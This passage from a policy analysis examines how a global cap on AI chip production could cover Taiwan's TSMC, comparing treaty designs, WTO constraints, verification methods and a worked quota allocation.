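The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest the United States has come to a numerical limit. It would have given most countries a quota of 790 million units of processing performance each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. But the United States and 18 allies had no quota, so the rule set no worldwide ceiling. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

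The current controls also have a different purpose from a cap. In announcing the November rule, BIS (2026) said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". A chip cap would slow that adoption among America's allies as well as its rivals.

### World Trade Organization rules

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the central treaty in WTO law, bans quotas and most other quantitative limits on exports. It does not ban limits on production, so a law that capped a factory's total output, wherever the chips went, would be legally safer than an export quota.

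A measure could break trade rules even if Taiwan called it a production policy. In 1986 Japan agreed with the United States to monitor the export prices of its computer chips. The European Community complained, and a GATT panel found in 1988 that Japan had broken Article XI, although its officials had relied mainly on informal guidance. In 2014 China lost a WTO case over its export quotas on rare earths, which are metals used in electronics. China dominated rare earth production much as Taiwan dominates AI chip production.

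The treaty's security exception, Article XXI, lets a government protect its "essential security interests" in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States argues that each government can judge for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, and in 2022 panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. A government that limited chips to prevent a future AI disaster might struggle to show that an emergency already existed. A binding UN Security Council resolution would provide a stronger defence, because another part of the exception covers actions taken to meet UN obligations to keep international peace.

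The practical risk is smaller than the legal one, because a WTO case requires a member to bring it and rulings are still easy to block. China's December 2022 complaint against American chip controls has produced no ruling.

WTO members could also agree to a waiver. In 2003 they granted one for the Kimberley Process, which bans trade in rough diamonds that lack certificates showing they did not finance rebel wars. Taiwan takes part in that scheme as a "rough diamond-trading entity", a label that avoids the question of statehood.

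### Compulsion or consent

American pressure would work faster than a Taiwanese law. TSMC cut off its second-largest customer within four months of a new American rule, whereas the 2023 trade agreement took 18 months to come into force. American controls also reach further than Taiwan's, because factories in South Korea and Japan use much of the same equipment. The controls have less effect on SMIC, which has kept developing more advanced chips despite them.

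A limit that rests only on an American regulation could also disappear quickly, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. A company deciding whether to build a factory that will run for decades might wait for the next administration. A Taiwanese statute would be harder to reverse because the legislature would have to vote to change it.

Compulsion would cause more resentment, especially if Washington capped factories in Taiwan and left those in Arizona alone. Many people in Taiwan would see this as an attempt to take the industry. Taiwanese officials have rejected suggestions that 40% to 50% of the island's chip production could move overseas, according to Tom's Hardware. An angry government could make a cap much harder to check, because American officials can demand documents from TSMC but cannot inspect a factory in Hsinchu without Taiwan's permission.

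Production would move slowly at first. Japan approved plans in October 2026 for TSMC to make 3 nm chips in Kumamoto, but the first phase will produce only 6,000 wafers a month, starting in December 2028, Newtalk reported. Economics minister Kung Ming-hsin has said the United States is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). But over a decade or more, a cap imposed through American technology would give foreign companies a strong reason to develop equipment that doesn't rely on it, and each success would weaken Washington's control over the factories.

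American pressure is therefore better suited to securing a short freeze, or getting Taiwan's government to negotiate, than to maintaining a production cap for many years. Even a willing Taiwanese government would have to consider how investors would react. Taiwan's main stock index fell 5.1% on the first trading day after Nvidia disclosed its review of shipments, and a production limit would threaten far more of the chip industry's income.

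## How a chip cap could be built to include Taiwan

The most detailed draft of an international agreement with a chip cap deals with Taiwan in two short passages. The draft suggests that Taiwan follow the rules without signing, and leaves negotiators to work out how. The arrangement they choose would decide who counts the chips, who can punish a breach, and whether Beijing or Taipei blocks the whole agreement.

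### Published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on frontier AI. Six would track newly made chips, but only two would limit how many chips factories make. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility, leaving out "sovereignty frictions", but warned that such problems may become obstacles before the technical ones do. That seems likely in Taiwan's case.

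One of the two proposals with a production limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 draft articles with commentary. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor all but the smallest groups of AI chips. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern it by consensus. Under Article VI, the council could limit the world's yearly output of AI chips. Countries could replace ageing chips and expand a little, but could not stockpile enough to race ahead after leaving the agreement. The article gives no figure for the limit and no method for dividing it among producers.

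Scher and colleagues acknowledge that Taiwan complicates their plan. They suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept routine or surprise inspections, much as it accepts nuclear inspections. The government in Taipei signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the United Nations, so they are wrong that Taiwan never signed it. Because Taiwan joined that treaty as a state, its compliance is weaker evidence that it could take part in a new treaty without joining it.

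The articles would need an explicit exception for Taiwan to take part without being a party. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate plants whose AI chips could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article VI, members are to presume against selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside a member state, so Taiwan could follow every rule and still lose access to ASML's machines.

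Taipei would probably worry more about Article X, which requires the agreement's technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. Reports on TSMC's factories would therefore go to Beijing, which wants the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to catch up with TSMC.

The other proposal with a production limit, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), lists production quotas alongside export controls and licences as tools for a "pause button" on large training runs.

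*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would limit training instead of chip production. It doesn't mention Taiwan, non-members or chip factories, but this is not evidence of a view on Taiwan, since a treaty about training can do without a rule on factories. Two of its routine clauses would still keep Taiwan out. The treaty is open to "all States", and governments must send their ratifications to the UN Secretary-General, whose lawyers treat Taiwan as part of China. It would also take effect after only two ratifications, so the United States and China could bring it into force by themselves.

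Other researchers have studied how to verify a production limit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes factory visits to determine the number and type of chips made, including checks on samples partway through production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds cameras, interviews with employees and audits of stock. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), satellite images and electricity use can confirm that a factory has shut down. Outsiders could therefore verify a complete halt without entering Taiwan, but they could not verify a cap that way, because a factory making AI chips looks much the same from above as one making phone chips.

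### Five designs

#### A US–Taiwan agreement tied to a wider treaty

The main chipmaking countries would sign a treaty that sets a world total. AIT and TECRO would sign a separate agreement in which Taiwan accepts its part of that total. Enforcement would then work like this:

1. Taiwan's legislature approves the agreement and passes a law on chip production.
2. The economics ministry divides Taiwan's ceiling among TSMC and any other producers.
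3. The treaty's inspectorate joins as a third party, as the IAEA did in the three-way nuclear agreement, and counts the chips.
4. If Taiwan exceeds its ceiling, the United States withholds equipment and spare parts until output falls. If the inspectorate loses access, American inspectors take over.

The link between the treaty and Taiwan's separate agreement needs the most care. If Taiwan's ceiling ran for a fixed term, it could still bind Taiwan after China had left the treaty. The agreement should therefore suspend the ceiling whenever another major producer leaves or refuses inspection. It also needs a rule for years when the treaty's members lower the world total, because Taiwan would have no vote on that decision. The simplest fair rule would be to cut every producer's ceiling by the same percentage.

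Taiwan would depend on the United States to represent it among the members. The United States has its own chip factories to protect, so the two governments' interests would sometimes conflict.

#### A special membership category

Negotiators could define a "chip-producing entity" in the treaty, as fisheries negotiators defined a fishing entity. Taiwan would promise in writing to be bound by the treaty, using a name that Beijing tolerates. A national government would have to keep the treaty's documents, because the UN Secretary-General would probably refuse to accept Taiwan's promise.

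Taiwan would then report its output and admit inspectors like any other member. If it exceeded its ceiling, the inspectorate would deduct the excess from the following year's ceiling. Members could stop supplying it with equipment if it committed repeated breaches. Taiwan could take disputes, including those with China, to arbitration.

Beijing would find Taiwan's vote the hardest part to accept. If members divided the total chip production allowed under the cap by consensus, as Pacific fisheries bodies do with tuna, Taipei could block Beijing on a matter of national security. Both sides might accept a narrower right, under which Taiwan would have to consent to any change to its own ceiling or to the rules for inspecting its factories, but would have no vote on training limits or sanctions.

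#### A certified pledge

Taiwan could also take part in the cap without signing anything. Its legislature would pass a law with the same limits as the treaty, its president would promise to keep them, and the treaty's members would decide whether Taiwan's system was good enough.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contrasts the IAEA, which inspects particular facilities, with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which checks whether whole jurisdictions meet its standards. Certifying jurisdictions suits Taiwan in principle, because a place can have its own laws and officials without being a state. But ICAO is a UN agency that does not admit Taiwan, so a new agency would need clear authority to deal with Taiwan.

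TSMC would need a certificate to buy equipment from the treaty's members and to sell chips to them. Members that need the chips might hesitate to stop buying them, so the threat to withhold equipment is more believable.

If certification required consensus, Beijing could block it for reasons unrelated to chips. Members could instead decide by a two-thirds majority, or each supplier's government could decide for itself. Leaving it to each government would avoid a public vote on Taiwan but could produce conflicting decisions.

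#### Control through suppliers alone

The United States and its allies could also limit TSMC's supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, without asking Taipei. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in large volumes. Limiting it would target AI chips more precisely than withholding machines and spare parts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four largest American AI chip designers used nearly all the supply of this memory in the second half of 2025, but only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers.

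South Korea and the United States, the home countries of these three companies, could therefore cap AI chip production by limiting how many memory stacks reach TSMC. The memory makers would report their shipments, and their governments would fine them for exceeding the limit. This would disrupt the production of phones and ordinary computers much less than a ban on lithography machines would.

Designers would look for ways around the limit, such as chips that need less of this memory, and Chinese companies are developing their own, so the limit would need regular revision. It also wouldn't give anyone the right to enter factories in Taiwan, so governments would be slow to notice if TSMC found another supplier.

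#### Beijing signs for Taiwan

This design fits the UN's practice best, but it fails once inspectors need to visit Hsinchu. As with chemical weapons inspections, Beijing has no power to let them in. Taiwan's officials would turn away anyone who arrived with Beijing's permission, because admitting them would concede Beijing's claim to the island. If TSMC exceeded the ceiling, the members could punish China for a breach it couldn't prevent or leave the breach unpunished.

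The treaty could also become more dangerous if members added Taiwan's share to China's. On paper, Beijing would then hold the right to make most of the world's AI chips, and it could ask to use part of that right in its own factories.

#### How the designs compare

| Design | Who consents | Who inspects | Penalty | Beijing's likely objection | Taipei's likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
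| US–Taiwan agreement tied to a treaty | Washington and Taipei, plus the treaty's members | The treaty's inspectorate, with American inspectors in reserve | Loss of equipment and parts; tariffs | It is an official agreement with Taipei | Washington speaks for Taiwan |
| Special membership | All members, including Beijing and Taipei | The treaty's inspectorate | Lower ceiling next year, then loss of equipment | Taipei gets a say in a security matter | The name, and Chinese inspectors |
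| Certified pledge | Taipei, then enough members to certify it | Auditors whom the members appoint | Loss of the certificate | Members deal with Taipei's officials | It follows rules it did not help write |
| Suppliers alone | The suppliers' governments | Nobody inside Taiwan; suppliers report shipments | Loss of memory, machines or parts | The same tools could hurt Chinese factories | It loses income without being asked |
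| Beijing signs | Beijing and the other members | Nobody in practice | None that would work | None | It denies that Taiwan governs itself |

Special membership would be the most durable option, because each government that controls factories would have made the promise itself. But an agreement through AIT and TECRO is much easier to reach, since Beijing and Taipei would not have to sign the same document. The treaty could include the membership category from the start, with the US–Taiwan agreement covering Taiwan until it becomes a member. A certified pledge is a reasonable fallback if Beijing rejects both. Supplier controls work better as the penalty in another design than on their own.

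### A worked allocation

This example limits computing power instead of the number of chips. Scher and colleagues measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The table lists the assumptions. Several are invented, and none is a forecast.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World cap | 15 million H100-equivalents a year | Invented |
| Typical AI chip | 2.5 H100-equivalents, built from two pieces of silicon | Rough guess for a Blackwell processor |
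| Pieces of silicon per wafer | 60 | Rough calculation for pieces of about 800 mm² on a 12-inch wafer |
| Pieces that work (the yield) | 70% | Within the usual range of 50–85% |
| Chips that survive packaging | 90% | Somewhat below the 95–99% for simpler packaging |
| TSMC's share of world output | 90% | A common estimate for advanced chips in general |
| Part of TSMC's output made in Taiwan | 85% | The economics ministry's estimate of advanced capacity in 2030 |

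The yield ranges, the 90% figure for TSMC and the method of converting chips into wafers come from Epoch AI. The cap allows 15 million ÷ 2.5 = 6 million chips. Each wafer produces:

60 ÷ 2 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 18.9 finished chips

The world would therefore need about 317,000 wafers a year. The four largest American designers used roughly 345,000 in 2025, about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers. The hypothetical cap would nearly freeze wafer use at the 2025 level, although newer chips would get more computing power out of each wafer.

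#### Territory or company

Taiwan's share of the total depends on whether the quota is allocated by territory or by company. If it is allocated by the territory where factories print the silicon, Taiwan gets 15 million × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 11.5 million H100-equivalents. If it is allocated by company, TSMC gets 13.5 million for all its plants worldwide.

| The quota follows | Plants it covers | H100-equivalents | Chips | Wafers a year |
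|---|---|---|---|---|
| The place of fabrication | TSMC's fabs in Taiwan | 11.5 million | 4.6 million | 243,000 |
| The company | All TSMC fabs, including those abroad | 13.5 million | 5.4 million | 286,000 |
| The place of packaging, if TSMC still did all of it in Taiwan | TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan | 13.5 million | 5.4 million | 286,000 |

The first two rows differ by 43,000 wafers a year, all from TSMC's plants abroad. The last row shows why a treaty must define where a chip is "made". Silicon from Arizona that TSMC packages in Taiwan could count against either place, or against both by mistake.

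Under a company quota, production could leave Taiwan without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose TSMC raised the overseas share of its output from 15% to 30%. Its fabs in Taiwan would then make 200,000 wafers of AI chips a year instead of 243,000, a fall of 18%. Under a territorial quota, Taiwan would keep its 243,000 wafers, and TSMC would need room within the American or Japanese quota to expand in either country.

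Taipei would therefore have good reason to insist on a territorial quota. That kind of quota would also fit the law better, since Taiwan's ministry cannot send inspectors to Arizona. TSMC's managers might prefer a company quota, because it would let them move production as costs and tariffs change.

#### Why wafers are a poor measure

Wafers are easy to count, but the number of working chips they produce depends on the yield. If the yield rose from 70% to 85%, Taiwan's 243,000 wafers would produce about 5.6 million chips instead of 4.6 million, which is 21% over its quota.

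A dishonest producer could hide chips by underreporting its yield. If TSMC reported a yield of 50% when the true figure was 70%, inspectors would let it process 340,000 wafers to reach its quota, and it could hide about 1.8 million extra chips. To catch this, inspectors would have to know the real yield, which is one of a chipmaker's most closely guarded secrets.

It would be better to count finished chips as they leave the packaging plant and compare the total with memory deliveries. At eight stacks of memory per chip, 1.8 million hidden chips would need more than 14 million extra stacks. Inspectors could find those in the memory makers' records without seeing how TSMC makes its silicon.

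#### Where the cap would hurt

The cap would affect TSMC's packaging plants more than its fabs. The fabs in Taiwan could use the same production lines to make more processors for phones and computers, but the packaging lines have few other customers. If we also assume that each packaging wafer holds 16 chips, TSMC's 5.4 million chips would need about 375,000 packaging wafers a year. Analysts expected TSMC's packaging capacity to reach about 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so around two-thirds of it would be idle.

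Idle production lines are expensive for TSMC. They are also a risk to everyone else, because the company could restart them quickly if the agreement collapsed. A cap close to current output would leave fewer lines idle. Each new plant adds to the capacity that a given cap would idle, so negotiators who want a cap have a reason to agree on it soon.

### A bargain between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun discussing the dangers of advanced AI without Taiwan. At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

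It is uncertain whether the phrase "minimum guardrails" describes what the US and Chinese leaders agreed on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) used the phrase and said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)), but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks.

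The guardrails probably do not concern chips, though outsiders cannot be sure without a text. The United States had tightened its chip export rules just before the meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the dispute over AI chips as unresolved. Washington wants China to have fewer advanced chips and Beijing wants more, but neither has publicly proposed that all countries make fewer.

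If the United States and China ever negotiated a cap on AI chip production, they could easily settle the main terms before anyone consulted Taipei. Scher and colleagues describe a path like this, which they call hypothetical. The two countries first exchange information, then lead the negotiations on monitoring chip production, and only later turn their work into a formal international agreement.

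#### How the bargain could go wrong for Taiwan

China would have little reason to accept a cap that froze the present distribution of chips. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and attributed only about 1.1 million of them to Chinese owners. Beijing would ask for a larger share of future production, and the two governments might take it from Taiwan's quota. In the worked example, another 10% of the world total for China would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If all of it came from Taiwan, the island would lose 13% of its quota.

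This danger is limited because American customers buy most of TSMC's chips, and Washington would not want to cut their supply to please Beijing. It might be more tempted to move part of Taiwan's quota to Arizona, which would leave American buyers no worse off.

Washington could impose a US–China deal on Taiwan for a while by controlling the supply of chipmaking equipment. But Beijing would want proof that TSMC was keeping to the limit, and only Taiwan's government can let inspectors into the factories. It would almost certainly refuse Chinese inspectors, so Beijing would have to trust inspectors from other countries or estimates based on shipments of memory chips. Taipei therefore can't stop the US and China from signing a deal, but it can make the deal very hard to verify.

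A deal reached without Taipei would also strain the Reagan administration's 1982 promise to Taiwan that the United States would not pressure it to negotiate with Beijing. The promise is not law and does not mention chips, but Taiwan's supporters in Congress would cite it, and they could hold up any part of the deal that needed new legislation.

#### The question of force

Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft would be the most dangerous part of such a bargain for Taiwan. It lets a member, as a last resort, use military force to destroy AI hardware if credible evidence shows that someone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. Ordinary chipmaking would not meet that test, but if Taipei refused inspections, Beijing could claim that Taiwan's factories were supplying a secret project.

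The article's two safeguards against abuse would do little to protect Taiwan. The article forbids using such action as a pretext for taking territory, but Beijing says that the island is already Chinese territory. The Executive Council reviews every case, but it decides by consensus, so China could block a finding against itself. A treaty that included Taiwan's factories would need a plain ban on using force against them.

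### Why Taipei might want a seat

Taiwan's strongest reason to take part is that a cap could restrict its factories whether or not it agrees. By taking part, it could argue for a territorial quota, object to particular inspectors and keep production data away from Beijing. It could also make its own ceiling depend on proof that China and South Korea were keeping to theirs.

A seat would also have political value for Taiwan, which has spent decades asking to join international bodies that could function without it. A chip cap is one of the few subjects on which other governments need something that only Taiwan can give. In return, Taiwan could ask for money to compensate chipmakers, better trade terms or firmer American promises on defence.

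The government could also want the cap for its own sake. If ministers take seriously the digital ministry's warnings about loss of control and a race between states, they may conclude that slowing the race would benefit Taiwan's people along with everyone else.

### Why Taipei might refuse

A minister who accepted the cap would have to explain to voters why Taiwan's most successful company must leave plants idle to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

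Many people in Taiwan also believe that the chip industry protects them from attack, an idea known as the "silicon shield". They expect the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips to make other countries help defend the island and China hesitate to invade. A cap might weaken this protection by shrinking the industry's future role, or it might strengthen it, because each chip would matter more if the world could make fewer of them. A company quota would be a greater threat to the shield, because it would make it easier for production to move abroad.

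The withdrawal terms could give Taiwan another reason to refuse to join. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a member that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and either remove its advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or permanently disable it. Most countries would lose data centres and perhaps a few factories, but Taiwan would have to dismantle TSMC's most advanced plants, so in practice it could never leave. Taipei should not accept that clause under any of the designs. A fairer rule would let Taiwan keep the factories under inspection after withdrawing and return to its last agreed ceiling if it rejoined.

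If Taiwan refused to take part, it would be betting that Washington and Beijing will fail to agree, which is likely for now. If they did agree, Taiwan would face a limit written by others, which the United States could enforce through its control over chipmaking equipment. Taipei would do better to tell Washington its conditions privately before the two powers settle on a number, because afterwards both would have to reopen their agreement to accommodate Taiwan.
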